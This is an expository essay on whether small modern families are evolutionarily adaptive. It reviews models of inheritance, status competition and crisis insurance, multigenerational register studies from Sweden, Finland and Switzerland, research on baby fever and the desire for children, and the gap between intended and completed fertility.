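Land and livestock make the trade-off sharper because parents can't give the same field or cow to two sons. Suppose a herder owns 40 cattle and each son needs ten to marry. Four sons can all marry, but if eight sons share the herd equally, each gets five and none can marry. If each son instead needs 20 cattle, the best number of sons falls to two.

Mace and another anthropologist, Alan Rogers, built models in which parents pass on wealth that their children need to reproduce. Colleran reports that in Mace's early models, rising costs of marriage and child-rearing could push the best number of children very low. In Rogers's models, people at the bottom of the social hierarchy often fail to reproduce. Parents who divide their wealth among many children therefore risk lowering the social position of all of them, while parents with few children may maintain or improve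 their children's position.

A natural experiment in rural Ethiopia, described in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, provides good evidence that inheritance can matter in this way. Men with more older brothers had smaller farms and lower reproductive success where families passed on land, but siblings made little difference where the government had redistributed it.

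In Colleran's classification, Rogers treats low fertility as adaptive now, while Mace treats it as a strategy that was adaptive in the past and may not be today. If Rogers is right, small wealthy families should eventually have more descendants than large families that started out equally wealthy. If the strategy is only left over from the past, parents with more children should still have more grandchildren wherever people can marry without an inheritance. Mace writes that researchers have yet to establish whether competition between siblings in modern societies is strong enough to affect fitness.

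Both models are weaker if parents can favour some children over others. The herder with eight sons could give ten cattle each to four of them and nothing to the rest. He would still have four married sons, with others in reserve in case one died. Before the transition, parents with property to pass on usually did something like this and did not limit births. Mace suggests that children who inherited nothing could join the army or the church or start a business, and that large families may have become harder to manage as such favouritism declined. That may partly explain small families, but equal treatment would then need its own explanation, because a parent maximizing fitness would favour one child whenever doing so led to more grandchildren.

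### Contests for resources

The cost of raising a successful child may also depend on what other parents spend. If a university takes the best-prepared tenth of applicants and every family pays for the same tutoring, the same children get in as would have without it, and all the families are poorer.

Hill and Reeve (2005), in *Low fertility in humans as the evolutionary outcome of snowballing resource games*, used game theory to study competition of this kind. They note that earlier attempts to show how selection could lead wealthier people to have fewer children had all predicted the opposite. In their model, people divide their effort between investing in offspring and generating more resources, and a family line's survival depends heavily on the resources it builds up. They looked for the evolutionarily stable division, which is one that nobody gains by abandoning while everyone else keeps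 to it.

A much cruder contest shows the logic. Two equally rich families each put a share *e* of their resources into competing and the rest, 1 − *e*, into having children. If the rival's share is *f*, a family's line survives with probability

*eᵃ* / (*eᵃ* + *fᵃ*),

where *a* measures how much it matters to be ahead. Each family's expected success is its number of children multiplied by this probability, and the stable share is *e* = *a*/(*a* + 2). When *a* = 1, each family spends a third of its resources on competing and two-thirds on children. When *a* = 4, the shares are reversed, so both families have half as many children. Neither has gained on the other, since each still has an even chance, but a family that went back to the old division would almost certainly lose.

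Hill and Reeve predict lower fertility where more resources are available and where greater effort to accumulate them sharply improves the chances of a family's descendants. On their account, low fertility is adaptive now. A family that stopped competing for resources might have more grandchildren at first, but its line would be more likely to die out later. Such competition is plausible, and private tutoring is one example, but it is doubtful that losing carries this penalty. Nettle and Pollet found that poor men in Britain are more often childless than rich men, but families in rich countries seldom die out for lack of money.

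Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper (2016), in *Status Competition, Inequality, and Fertility*, modelled parents who invest in their children's social rank as well as their skills. In their model, both kinds of investment rose and fertility fell substantially under conditions like those of the demographic transition, especially when inequality was high and competition for status was intense. This could explain why parents keep spending more on each child, but they might do so even if high rank no longer led to more descendants. The number of grandchildren they can expect depends on whether rank still has that effect.

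### Insurance against ruin

The size of a family line multiplies from one generation to the next, so one disastrous generation can cancel the gains of several good ones. James Boone and Karen Kessler proposed that high-status families with few children might survive crises that wipe out most lower-status families.

Suppose couples in one line have four surviving children each, so the line doubles every generation, but a crisis reduces it to a tenth of its size. Couples in another line have three surviving children each and use what they save to protect their position. Their line grows by half in an ordinary generation and stays the same size in a crisis. After three ordinary generations and a crisis, the first line is 2³ × 0.1 = 0.8 times its original size and the second is 1.5³, or about 3.4 times. After nine ordinary generations and a crisis, the first line is larger, at about 51 times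 its original size compared with 38 for the second. The smaller families leave more descendants only if crises come more often than about once in nine generations, or roughly every 250 years.

A related argument is that parents have extra children as insurance when many die unpredictably, and need fewer when mortality falls. This probably explains part of the fall in births, but not why couples stop at one or two when they could safely raise four.

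If small families are insurance against disaster, low fertility may be adaptive now even though it leads to fewer grandchildren, because the gain comes only with the next crisis. This makes the idea hard to test, since finding no benefit after four generations doesn't rule out a benefit in the fifth. Colleran asks how many generations researchers should count, and why people would switch from maximizing success over one generation to maximizing it over several. Researchers who modelled competition between late-breeding lines with few children and early-breeding lines with many found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which the small families won.

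It is even harder for smaller families to leave more descendants when fertility is below replacement. At 1.4 children per woman, a line shrinks by 30% each generation even without a disaster. Suppose this line and a line of three-child families start at the same size, and a crisis comes after nine ordinary generations. Even if the crisis harmed none of the smaller families, it would have to kill 99.9% of the larger families' descendants for the two lines to end up the same size.

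## Do small families in fact leave more descendants?

If having few children is adaptive, small families must at some point overtake large ones in number of descendants. Collins, in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, applies this to the money and time that parents put into each child. Such investment raises fitness only if it eventually leads to more children; otherwise, the family has gained only status.

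For a couple with two children to leave as many descendants as a couple with three, their children must have 50% more children each on average, or later generations must make up the shortfall. Researchers therefore have to count grandchildren and, if possible, great-grandchildren, rather than only show that children from large families do somewhat worse.

According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, many early studies of low fertility were theoretical analyses of whether it could be adaptive in the long run, and did not examine what people actually did.

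In an early study, Kaplan and colleagues examined men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, report that the men's family sizes did not maximize fitness, but that men with more children had children with less education and lower incomes. Another study, of US military personnel and German physicians, also found no reproductive gain from low fertility. These samples may not have been typical of their countries. The researchers could also follow the families only as far as the children's own reproduction, so small families could still bring a gain in later generations.

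### Four generations in Uppsala

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) used much better records in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace 96% of this cohort, and all their registered descendants, up to 2009. The cohort's parents had 3.2 children on average and the cohort had 1.7, so the records cover the move to small families.

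The researchers grouped cohort members by the number of children their parents had, then compared the groups on three measures of social and economic success (school marks, university entry and family income) and three of reproductive success (survival to 16, marriage by 40 and number of children). They adjusted for the parents' social class, the mother's age and marital status, and the cohort member's birthweight, among other things.

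People from large families did worse in school and at work. Compared with those from families of one or two children, people from families of seven or more had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower and incomes 0.21 standard deviations lower. For entering university the gap was 0.96 on the same scale. The unadjusted figures show how the gaps developed in later generations:

| | Parents of cohort member had 1–2 children | 3–4 children | 7 or more |
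|---|---|---|---|
| **Entered university** | | | |
| Cohort members | 14.8% | 12.9% | 4.0% |
| Their children | 37.0% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Their grandchildren | 41.4% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| **Average number of children** | | | |
| Cohort members | 1.65 | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| Their children | 1.78 | 1.84 | 1.86 |
| Their grandchildren (by 2009) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The advantage in schooling was still there two generations later, though much smaller, but there was no matching advantage in reproduction. Of children from the largest families, 87.1% reached 16, compared with 90.4% of those from the smallest. Even so, the two groups had the same average number of children in the table, which counts people who died young as having none. In the next generation, people descended from families of seven or more had slightly more children than those descended from families of one or two, by 0.15 standard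 deviations after adjustment.

On these averages, a couple with seven children would have between 11 and 12 grandchildren and about 21 great-grandchildren. A couple with two children would have three or four grandchildren and about six great-grandchildren. The larger family would therefore still have about 3.5 times as many descendants in the third generation, the same ratio as in the first.

The last row of the table is incomplete evidence, because most of the cohort's grandchildren had not finished having children by 2009. Descendants of large and working-class families tended to have children younger, so they had completed more of their childbearing by then. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for age at first birth. They add that starting early does not necessarily help a family line in the long run. If early and late starters have the same number of children,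 early starters have an advantage only while the population is growing. When fertility is below replacement, shorter generations may make the line die out sooner.

Goodman and colleagues also ran the test from the cohort members' own family sizes. Because some descendants were elderly in 2009 and others were babies, the researchers needed a measure that combined the generations. They estimated each cohort member's fitness as

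*F* = Σ *rᵢvᵢ*,

where *rᵢ* is the cohort member's relatedness to descendant *i* (½ for a child, ¼ for a grandchild and so on) and *vᵢ* is the number of further children that this descendant could expect, given his or her age, sex and existing children. A grandchild who could expect 1.8 more children would add 0.45 to the total, and a grandchild past childbearing would add nothing.

*F* rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children, for people from both higher and lower social classes, and did not flatten even among the largest families. The number of children a person had correlated at 0.84 with estimated fitness. If a moderate family size were best, *F* would have fallen above that size. The best number of children was therefore far above the average of 1.7.

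One result does give the adaptive models some support. Sons of professionals and managers had 1.92 children on average and sons of unskilled workers 1.52, mainly because more of the workers' sons were childless. This advantage of a higher-class background was also greater for people from small families. Parents who secured a good position for a son therefore gained some grandchildren. But even if having two sons instead of three had moved an unskilled worker's family all the way into the professional class, each son would have had only about 26% more children, and the family needed 50% more to end up with as many grandchildren. For daughters, the difference between these classes was tiny (1.78 against 1.73), and by the next generation it had disappeared for the descendants of both sons and daughters.

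The cohort comes from one part of a country with an unusually strong welfare state. Family size might matter more for reproduction where poverty often prevents people from marrying. The study is also observational, so it can't prove that having fewer siblings caused the better school results.

### Status without descendants

In the Swedish records, small families gained schooling and income but no additional descendants. *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success* (Lawson, Makoli and Goodman, 2013), a further study of the same cohort, discusses how the disadvantages of having many siblings persist in later generations. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* similarly finds that when couples began to stop having children earlier, their children grew up taller on average. Height and good exam results are real benefits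 that parents may reasonably want, but they raise fitness only if they lead to more descendants.

In Uppsala the gain in schooling from a small family was greatest in the higher classes. Goodman and colleagues cite a likely reason from the sociologist Douglas Downey. The state pays for basic schooling, so a worker's fifth child gets much the same as the first. Wealthy parents can also buy private tuition, which they have to divide among their children. The parents who could most easily afford another child therefore had the most to lose in status by having one. This helps explain why the well-off have small families, the problem Vining raised, but only if such parents are pursuing status for their children and not the most grandchildren.

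### Large families before the transition

In Sweden after 1915, nearly everyone who wanted to raise a child could keep it alive. Family size may have affected children's survival more where food was short, and selection could then have favoured smaller families.

Gillespie and colleagues used Finnish church registers to test whether smaller families left more descendants. They studied 437 mothers born between 1709 and 1815, who had 2,888 children and 6,470 grandchildren. Frosts and wet harvests often led to famine, and on average fewer than half of a mother's children lived to have children of their own. The 189 women from landowning families averaged 7.5 births and 18 grandchildren, while the 248 landless women averaged 5.9 births and 12 grandchildren.

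In both groups, the more children a woman bore, the smaller the share who grew up to become parents. Among landowners this made no difference to the number of grandchildren per birth, because the children who became parents had larger families. Landless families had no such offsetting increase, and each additional birth lowered their average number of grandchildren per birth by 0.12. Gillespie and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off between the number and quality of children that appears when resources are scarce.

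The total number of grandchildren can keep rising even as the number per birth falls. At the sample's average of 6.6 births, landless women had about 1.9 grandchildren per birth. If the researchers' line holds along its whole length, a landless woman with four births would have had about nine grandchildren and one with ten births about 15. The total would have stopped rising only at around 11 births. Poor mothers would therefore have had far fewer grandchildren if they had stopped at two or three births.

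Other historical records show harm to children in large families. Penn and Smith found that children in larger families in nineteenth-century Utah were less likely to survive, mainly the later-born. In *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, Lynch (2016) used a two-century genealogy and found that each additional sibling shortened a person's life on average. The size of the effect changed over time with living conditions, and Lynch attributes parents' influence on their children's fitness more to resources and care than to genes. Gillespie and colleagues report that among farmers and herders in Kenya, the gain in grandchildren shrank for women with more than six or seven children who survived to age five. This effect was strongest in the poorest families.

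These disadvantages could help explain why women in high-fertility societies did not have a baby every year, but they are far too small to favour modern family sizes. In *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, Lawson and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder conclude that several factors limited harmful competition between siblings in conditions like those in which humans evolved. They accept that the trade-off shaped the body's upper limits on reproduction, but think it plays only a modest role in why some people have more children than others. In their view, limiting births clearly looks like a strategy only once the demographic transition begins.

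In an earlier review, Lawson and Ruth Mace gather evidence that modernization increases the social and economic rewards of a small family, especially for the wealthy. Together, the two reviews suggest that having many siblings became a greater handicap in the competition for status while it was ceasing to threaten children's lives, which is awkward for the adaptive models.

### The risk of raising no children

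Parents might also limit births by having only enough children to be fairly sure that at least one survives. Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa (2012) examined this idea in *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, using records of 1,947 Finnish mothers who first gave birth between 1880 and 1979. They define "breeding failure" as a mother raising no child to the age of 15.

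If each child survives with probability *s* and deaths are independent, a mother of *n* children loses them all with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. In the 1880s about 73% of children survived, so a mother of five would have had a 0.27⁵, or about 0.14%, chance of losing them all. The actual risk at that decade's average family size was about 2%, presumably because disease and poverty killed several children in the same household. Among all mothers in that decade, including those with only one or two children, about 7% raised none.

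As survival improved, mothers needed fewer births to keep the risk of losing every child below 5%. They needed four in the 1880s, three in the 1900s and one by the 1930s. Actual family size fell more slowly, from 5.3 children per mother in the 1880s to 4.6 in the 1900s and 3.2 in the 1930s. Women began to postpone their first birth only around 1970, when even a late start carried almost no risk of losing every child.

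Liu and colleagues counted how many of each mother's children became parents themselves, and found that the average stayed at about two throughout. Mothers who started having children in the 1880s averaged 5.3 births and those who started in the 1950s only 2.4, but both groups had 2.0 children who became parents. The researchers conclude that, in this sense, the later mothers were as fit as the earlier ones.

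This is true of the absolute number of children who became parents, but selection depends on relative fitness. A woman in the 1950s was competing with other women of the 1950s, and in every decade mothers with fewer children generally had fewer who became parents. In the 1950s, 83% of children later became parents. At that rate, a mother of five would have had about four children who became parents, twice the average. The figures leave out women who never gave birth, and the researchers had complete information on the children's reproduction for only a third of the mothers.

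Avoiding failure may be a good description of what guided these women. But once child deaths became rare, it would leave a woman with fewer descendants than she could have had, so it doesn't show that small families are adaptive now. It also predicts that many women would have been content with one child by the 1930s, when the average mother still had three.

Inherited position didn't make much difference in Finland either. Middle- and upper-class mothers had more children than lower-class mothers who started at the same age, and their children survived somewhat better. But after adjusting for the number of births, their children were no more likely to become parents. If passing on wealth helped small families leave more descendants, the benefit should have appeared among these children.

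### Could the gain still be hidden?

A defender of the adaptive models can reply that three or four generations are too few. *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* (Young, Chesterton and colleagues, 2023) followed family lines for about ten generations, using genealogies from two Swiss parishes, Linthal and Elm. It estimated what share of the 1990 gene pool came from each of 3,475 people born between 1575 and 1735. Nearly three-quarters had no descendants left in their parish. Among the 2,230 with full records, the number of children explained 28% of the variation in genetic contribution some 320 years later, and the number of grandchildren explained 57%.

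If large families had a delayed disadvantage, people with many siblings should each have contributed less to later generations. In the Swiss data they contributed slightly more. The researchers suggest that siblings may have helped one another, or that parents with more resources had both more children and more successful ones. The count also missed descendants who emigrated, which makes it less precise. *The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome*, a study of early settlers in Québec, also links later success to family size, measured by the number of a couple's children who married.

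Both studies start with people who lived long before the transition, so neither tests whether modern small families leave more descendants after ten generations, and such a test will take another two centuries. The Swedish figures already make a long-run gain unlikely, though, because the advantage in education and income that is supposed to produce extra descendants is fading before any have appeared. The number of siblings a cohort member had explained 2.0% of the variation in university attendance within the cohort, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren. The income gap had almost disappeared by the grandchildren's generation.

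The argument from rare crises is harder to dismiss. Sweden suffered no famine or invasion between 1915 and 2009, so the Uppsala records provide little evidence about whether small, well-placed families would have come through one better. Historians could test this with registers that span a known famine, by comparing families of different sizes that were equally wealthy beforehand. The older Finnish records offer limited evidence, because those families lived through repeated crop failures and epidemics. The landowners, who had the most to protect, got as many grandchildren from each birth in a large family as in a small one. But Gillespie and colleagues followed only two generations of descendants and did not compare famine years with ordinary ones. No existing data can count against the claim that the decisive crisis is still to come.

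A third reply is that large and small families already differed in health or wealth, which could hide a real disadvantage of having many siblings. Class cannot have hidden much in Uppsala, since it was almost unrelated to family size among the parents and the researchers adjusted for it. They could not fully adjust for health or for any inherited tendency to have many children. But for a couple with two children to have as many grandchildren as a couple with three, the average number of grandchildren per child would have to be a third lower in the larger family. In Uppsala, that average was almost the same in families of one or two children (1.65) as in families of three or four (1.68). A hidden reduction of a few per cent is quite possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if other differences between the families had offset a reduction of a third almost exactly.

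Researchers could settle the matter more directly by using twin births, as economists have done to study schooling. Gillespie and colleagues cite earlier Finnish research in which twins increased a mother's fitness only where food was plentiful and fairly reliable. Researchers could repeat this comparison with modern registers, counting grandchildren where the economists measured school results. They would need to allow for the health risks of twin births, but these are much smaller in a rich country today than they were in historical Finland.

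The last reply is that small families left more descendants in the past, even if they no longer do. On this view, low fertility need not be adaptive today, and the fertility decline may be a case of evolutionary mismatch. The view is partly testable, since its supporters should be able to identify a society where people who stopped having children early had more grandchildren. In the Finnish and Kenyan records, the returns to another child diminished only in families far larger than modern ones. Registers cover only a few centuries of farming life, but human motives are much older, so researchers have to rely on studies of recent hunter-gatherers for evidence about earlier conditions. Gillespie and colleagues note that in some of these studies, the children of mothers with more births did better than other children.

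## Do people have an evolved desire for children?

In the Swedish and Finnish records, couples who had fewer children had fewer descendants. One possible reason people choose small families anyway is that they never evolved much of a desire for children. For nearly all of human history, sex led to babies whether or not anyone wanted them, so a desire for sex and a readiness to care for babies once they arrived might have been enough. Colleran lists a version of this idea, called "adaptive lag", in which natural selection has not shaped minds to optimise family size and modern contraception has separated sex from births.

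The rival hypothesis is that selection also produced a wish to have children. Such a wish could have raised fitness long before the Pill, because people could already abstain from sex, marry late, end a pregnancy or abandon a newborn. Those who wanted children would have done these things less often.

Once contraception is reliable, the two hypotheses make different predictions. If people have only a sex drive and a readiness to care for children, most should use contraception and few should long for a child they have never had, though some would still become parents by accident or because their relatives expected it. If people also wish for children, many should deliberately stop using contraception, and some should go to great trouble to become parents even when they cannot conceive through sex.

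Many couples stop using contraception to have a child. The sex-and-care hypothesis cannot explain this without another factor, most obviously social expectations. It is harder to determine whether the wish for a child evolved or was learned.

### Baby fever

Anna Rotkirch, who directs the Population Research Institute in Finland, collected Finnish accounts of longing for a child. Salon (2012) quotes one description, "a painful longing in my whole being". Rotkirch told the magazine that the urge seems strongest in the late twenties, though some women had felt it since their early teens.

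Econlib's *Baby Fever* (2010) reports a survey that asked 1,560 Finns whether they had ever felt a strong wish for a child of their own. More than two-thirds of women in their twenties had, compared with less than half of men. Among people in their thirties, 14% of women and 30% of men had never felt it. Women were more than three times as likely as men to feel it often. But men and women want almost the same number of children in most countries, so a stronger longing does not necessarily mean wanting a larger family.

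Rotkirch, Basten and colleagues (2012), in *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation*, studied the longing for a baby among Finnish men. This longing was unrelated to income or education, and it led to a child less often than women's longing did. About a third of the men said they first felt it when they were already trying to have a child, so it cannot have prompted their decision to try.

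Brase and Brase (2012), in *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, tested three explanations of baby fever. It might be nothing more than the sex drive and the instinct to care for babies, it might come from culture, or it might be an adaptation that helps people time their births. Their samples were 853 young adults who were not students and 337 who were, according to GoodTherapy's *What Causes ‘Baby Fever’ in Adults?* Live Science reports that women averaged 4.22 and men 2.69 on a scale from 1 to 9. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so most people did not crave a baby constantly. The difference between the sexes narrowed with age, as women felt the desire less often and men more often.

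The desire for a baby was distinct from the desire for sex, which counts against the idea that people want only sex and become parents as a side effect. Attitudes to gender roles did little to explain who wanted a baby. The desire was stronger in people who had enjoyed contact with babies, and weaker in those who dwelt on crying and nappies or on the expense of a child and the harm to their career. An evolved desire might well respond to such things, but so would an ordinary decision about whether having a child would be pleasant.

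Rotkirch (2026) argues in *Think about it all the time* that young women in particular have evolved to respond to cues about whether it is a good time to have a child. In Finnish surveys, about one person in seven first felt baby fever when falling in love or in a steady relationship, and about as many when a friend or relative had a baby. Rotkirch also describes an American experiment in which young adults who looked at happy pictures of parents with children reported a stronger longing for a baby than the control groups did, largely because the pictures made them feel empathy.

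Experiments like this are valuable because the rest of the evidence is mostly correlational. In *The evolved psychological mechanisms of fertility motivation*, McAllister, Pepper and colleagues (2016) criticize the whole field for this and add that researchers have done little work outside rich Western countries. But even a good experiment with pictures shows only that the desire for children responds to babies, and people may have learned that response.

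Far fewer Finns reported ever having had baby fever in 2023 than in 2007. Genes cannot have changed noticeably in 16 years, so baby fever must depend heavily on people's surroundings. Rotkirch can explain the fall by a change in cues, since people who see fewer babies and hear more about the hardships of motherhood should feel less longing. This is plausible, but a purely cultural theory predicts the same fall.

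In the British study *Participants reporting greater desire to have children demonstrate weaker preferences*, childless men and women rated faces of different ages, and those who most wanted children had weaker preferences for youthful faces. The researchers had predicted the opposite. If the desire for children evolved for reproduction, people who feel it strongly might be expected to prefer younger, more fertile partners. The participants who most wanted children may have been looking for a reliable co-parent, which would also make evolutionary sense.

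### A drive to nurture

The evidence for an evolved response to babies themselves is stronger. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that large eyes, a high forehead and round cheeks make adults want to look after an infant. *Neural systems and hormones mediating attraction to infant and child faces* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2015) reviews the evidence and describes this attraction as an adaptation that improves infants' chances of survival.

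Parsons, Young and colleagues (2011), in *The Motivational Salience of Infant Faces Is Similar for Men and Women*, tested 71 people aged 17 to 24 with little or no experience of caring for infants. They rated the attractiveness of 35 infant and 35 adult faces. In a separate task, each face stayed on the screen for five seconds unless participants pressed keys to lengthen or shorten the time. Women rated the infants as more attractive than men did, but both sexes worked equally hard to keep looking at them. Both looked longest at the infants with the most babyish features.

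The sex difference in ratings of infant faces was barely statistically significant, and the difference for adult faces narrowly missed significance, so the study is weak evidence that women find infants in particular more attractive than men do. Participants also rated infants no higher than average-looking adults and looked at them no longer. Earlier research did find that women make more effort to see infants than to see dolls or kittens, according to *Impact of parity and salivary hormonal levels on motivation toward infant emotions* (Sinisalo et al., 2024).

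These results do little to distinguish between the two hypotheses. Both predict that adults will be drawn to babies that already exist, and a person can enjoy looking at a baby without wanting to have one.

In *The Limits to Low Fertility*, Foster (2000) argues that people evolved a predisposition to nurture, rather than to have children as such. In Foster's account, people, unlike other animals, are aware of this predisposition and can foresee that a baby would satisfy it, so they form a conscious wish to have one. *Offspring* (2003), a volume on the biology and demography of fertility, makes the related point that births begin parenthood and are not an end in themselves.

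Foster also predicted that fertility had probably fallen about as far as it could, because the need to nurture, along with social norms, would lead most women to want at least one child. Fertility has since fallen much further in many countries, but the theory behind the forecast may still be right. South Korea's rate of 0.72 in 2023 could occur even if most women had children, for example if 60% had an average of 1.2 each. Some women without children may also have wanted them.

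In the psychologist Warren Miller's model, lasting traits such as a fondness for babies give rise to desires, desires to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. A person may be very fond of babies but not intend to become a parent this year. *Psychological fertility motivations and short-term fertility plans among partnered Chinese adults* uses the model and finds three kinds of motive for having children: emotional fulfilment, practical or traditional benefits, and family responsibility. Only emotional fulfilment looks much like baby fever, and the other two could lead people to have children without any longing for them.

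### Treatment, adoption and expectation

Some people go through years of fertility treatment, which is expensive and often fails. People who wanted only sex would have no reason to do this. Rotkirch reports that assisted reproduction contributes between 3% and almost 9% of total fertility, depending on the country and the method of calculation. In a country with a TFR of 1.4, that would be between 0.04 and 0.13 children per woman.

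The desire for children also appears where sex could not lead to a child. In *Lesbian and Gay Individual Parenting Desires in Heteronormative Contexts*, 84.6% of the gay and lesbian participants wanted children and 64.6% intended to have them.

Adoptive parents usually raise a child who is genetically unrelated to them. People go to great lengths to adopt, yet few are eager to leave descendants by donating sperm or eggs. This fits Foster's account well, since adoptive parents seek the experience of raising a child. Infertile couples who try treatment before adoption may want a biological child, but adoption is also slow and uncertain, so their choice is weak evidence of that preference.

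Cultural expectations could explain much of this behaviour equally well. A person who grows up assuming that adults have children may see not having them as a personal failure, and may pay for treatment. *Threat of biographical disruption*, a study of infertility after cancer, found that 60% of the women and 54% of the men who answered had wanted to be a parent for as long as they could remember. Others had assumed that they would marry and have children like everybody else. The lifelong wish sounds more like an instinct, but it could also be learned, because children learn very early what adults are supposed to do.

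Direct measures of expectation have so far explained little. Brase and Brase's studies found weak results for gender roles. *Fears and desires* (Arıcı, 2026) surveyed 1,582 married women in Türkiye and also found only weak correlations between attitudes to gender roles and the desire for children. Women who were less satisfied with their marriages wanted children slightly more, which fits poorly with the idea that security prompts the desire. But questionnaires on gender roles would miss an expectation that nearly everyone in a society shares, because respondents' answers would hardly vary.

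McAllister suggested to Vice that baby fever is less visible in traditional populations because people there have a child when they want one. If so, the longing would be a sign of a delay between wanting a child and having one. Researchers could test this by asking people in these populations who are struggling to conceive whether they feel the same longing. If they do, despite having very different ideas about parenthood, the case for an evolved desire for children would be much stronger.

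On present evidence, the bare sex-and-care hypothesis is wrong about people's motives, since many want a child before they have one, but it may still be right about what selection produced. Foster's theory explains this wish by a fondness for looking after children and the ability to plan ahead, without a separate instinct for having them. It also accounts for adoption better than a wish for descendants would. Either way, the wish could fade after one or two children without having greatly reduced how many our ancestors had, because sex would usually have gone on producing more.

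### Ideal, intended and achieved family size

Demographers distinguish the number of children people would ideally like from the number they plan to have (intended fertility) and the number they end up having (completed fertility). The fertility gap is the difference between the number people want and the number they have, and it can be quite different depending on whether "want" refers to the ideal or the intended number.

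Many studies compare young people's intentions with the current total fertility rate, which mixes two generations and is distorted when people postpone births. In *The Gap Between Lifetime Fertility Intentions and Completed Fertility*, Beaujouan and Berghammer (2019) avoided these problems by following birth cohorts in 19 European countries and the United States. They compared the number of children that women aged 20 to 24 intended to have, mostly from surveys in the 1990s, with the number that women in the same cohorts had by about age 40.

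In every country, women had fewer children on average than they had intended. Austrian women born in the early 1970s intended 1.95 and had 1.67, a gap of 0.28. In Italy, Greece and Spain the gap was more than 0.6. The gap was relatively small in Britain, France and the United States, though in the United States this was probably partly because many women had unplanned births. Highly educated women usually fell furthest short. In Spain and Switzerland, they had 0.9 fewer children than they had intended when they were in their late twenties, while the least educated women had 0.3 fewer.

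Much of the gap seems to come from women who had no children. Only 5.8% of the Austrian women intended to remain childless, but 19.9% did. If the additional 14% had each had two children, average fertility would have been 0.28 higher, enough to close the Austrian gap. In Italy and Spain about 22% remained childless, some 20 percentage points more than intended. If those additional women had each had two children, average fertility would have been 0.4 higher, closing up to two-thirds of the gap. These calculations are hypothetical, because the study did not follow individual women, but they suggest that failing to start a family contributes more to the gap than stopping before reaching the intended number of children.

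Intentions have also changed a great deal over time. Beaujouan and Berghammer cite earlier studies that allow a comparison:

| Women | Intended in early adulthood | Achieved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first interviewed in 1962 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| Norway, born 1953–1957 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| United States, born 1957–1964 | 2.22 | 1.97 | 0.25 |
| Austria, born in the early 1970s | 1.95 | 1.67 | 0.28 |

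Between the two American groups, completed fertility fell by 0.7 children per woman, while intended fertility fell by about 1.45. The later women had fewer children because they intended to have fewer. New obstacles are a poor explanation for the decline, since these women came much closer to having the number they planned.

The recent decline in American fertility looks different. *Trends and Levels in Men’s and Women’s Fertility Goals* cites research showing that the total number of children Americans intend to have fell only slightly after the Great Recession of 2008, while more people missed or revised the goals they had set when young.

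What 20-year-olds say about how many children they want may not be a reliable plan. Some may describe a typical two-child family because an interviewer has asked for a number. Others change their minds after discovering how much they enjoy their work or their freedom. A woman who planned two children at 21, decided at 30 that she wanted none, and is childless and content at 45 adds two children to the fertility gap, although nothing prevented her from doing what she wanted.

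Lazzari and Beaujouan (2026), in *Infertility and Unrealized Ideal Family Size*, tried to exclude such cases by asking people near the end of their reproductive years. They used survey responses from 6,465 women and 4,589 men aged 42 to 50 in ten countries in Europe and Latin America. Respondents gave the number of children they personally would like to have or would have liked to have. Women's average ideal ranged from 2.19 children in Austria to 2.65 in Moldova, but the average number they had was below two in every country. The gap ranged from 0.42 children in Czechia to 0.73 in the United Kingdom. In some countries, up to half of the respondents wished they had had more children.

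People changing their minds therefore cannot explain the whole gap between intended and actual family size, since many still wanted more children when it was too late. But someone may honestly say that three children would have been ideal, even though they decided at the time that a third was not worth the money or the lost sleep. The wording of the question also makes a large difference in Britain, which had one of the smaller gaps in Beaujouan and Berghammer's comparison of intentions but the largest in this comparison of ideals.

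### What gets in the way

The UN Population Fund's 2025 survey of about 14,000 people in 14 countries found that one in five had not had, or did not expect to have, the number of children they wanted. When asked what stood in the way, 39% named financial limits, though the share ranged from 19% in Sweden to 58% in South Korea. Only 12% named infertility or difficulty conceiving. These reasons are self-reported, and people may find it easier to cite money than doubts about a partner. The figures also do not measure how many births each obstacle prevents.

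Cui, Boertien and Esteve (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of Self-Declared Obstacles to Unachieved Fertility*, propose a way to turn such answers into births. In a 2018 Spanish survey, women gave their main reason for not having a child, or another child. For each age, the researchers add the share of women who name an obstacle to the actual birth rate:

birth rate without the obstacle = actual birth rate + share of women naming the obstacle.

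In a hypothetical example, removing one obstacle raises the average number of first births per woman from 0.73 to 0.90. The total effect on births is larger because some of the additional mothers also have a second child.

The method gives an upper limit because it assumes that a woman who names an obstacle would have a baby as soon as it disappeared. In practice, she might find a partner but still be unable to afford a child. The researchers count problems with partners, health and material circumstances as obstacles, but treat "not ready" as a preference. This choice matters because a woman who is not ready at 28 may be ready at 38 but unable to conceive, so the same missing birth would count as a preference in one survey and a health problem in another.

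Starting late probably explains many of these cases. Rotkirch cites an estimate that couples who want to be reasonably sure of conceiving two children naturally should start trying well before the woman turns 30. But waiting can have economic advantages. For Finnish women born between 1960 and 1980 who came from well-off families, the best age for a first birth on economic grounds alone would have been 32.2, three years later than the actual average. Since 2010, fewer women in rich countries have become mothers before 30, but the share having a first child after 35 has hardly risen to make up for it.

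Lazzari and Beaujouan measured infertility by asking whether respondents had ever tried to conceive for at least 12 months without success. Among childless people, women who had were 26% more likely to have fewer children than they wanted, and men were 17% more likely. For those with one child, the figures were 19% and 12%. Part of the association may arise because people who badly want children try for longer and so are more likely to discover that they are infertile, while people who never try cannot report infertility.

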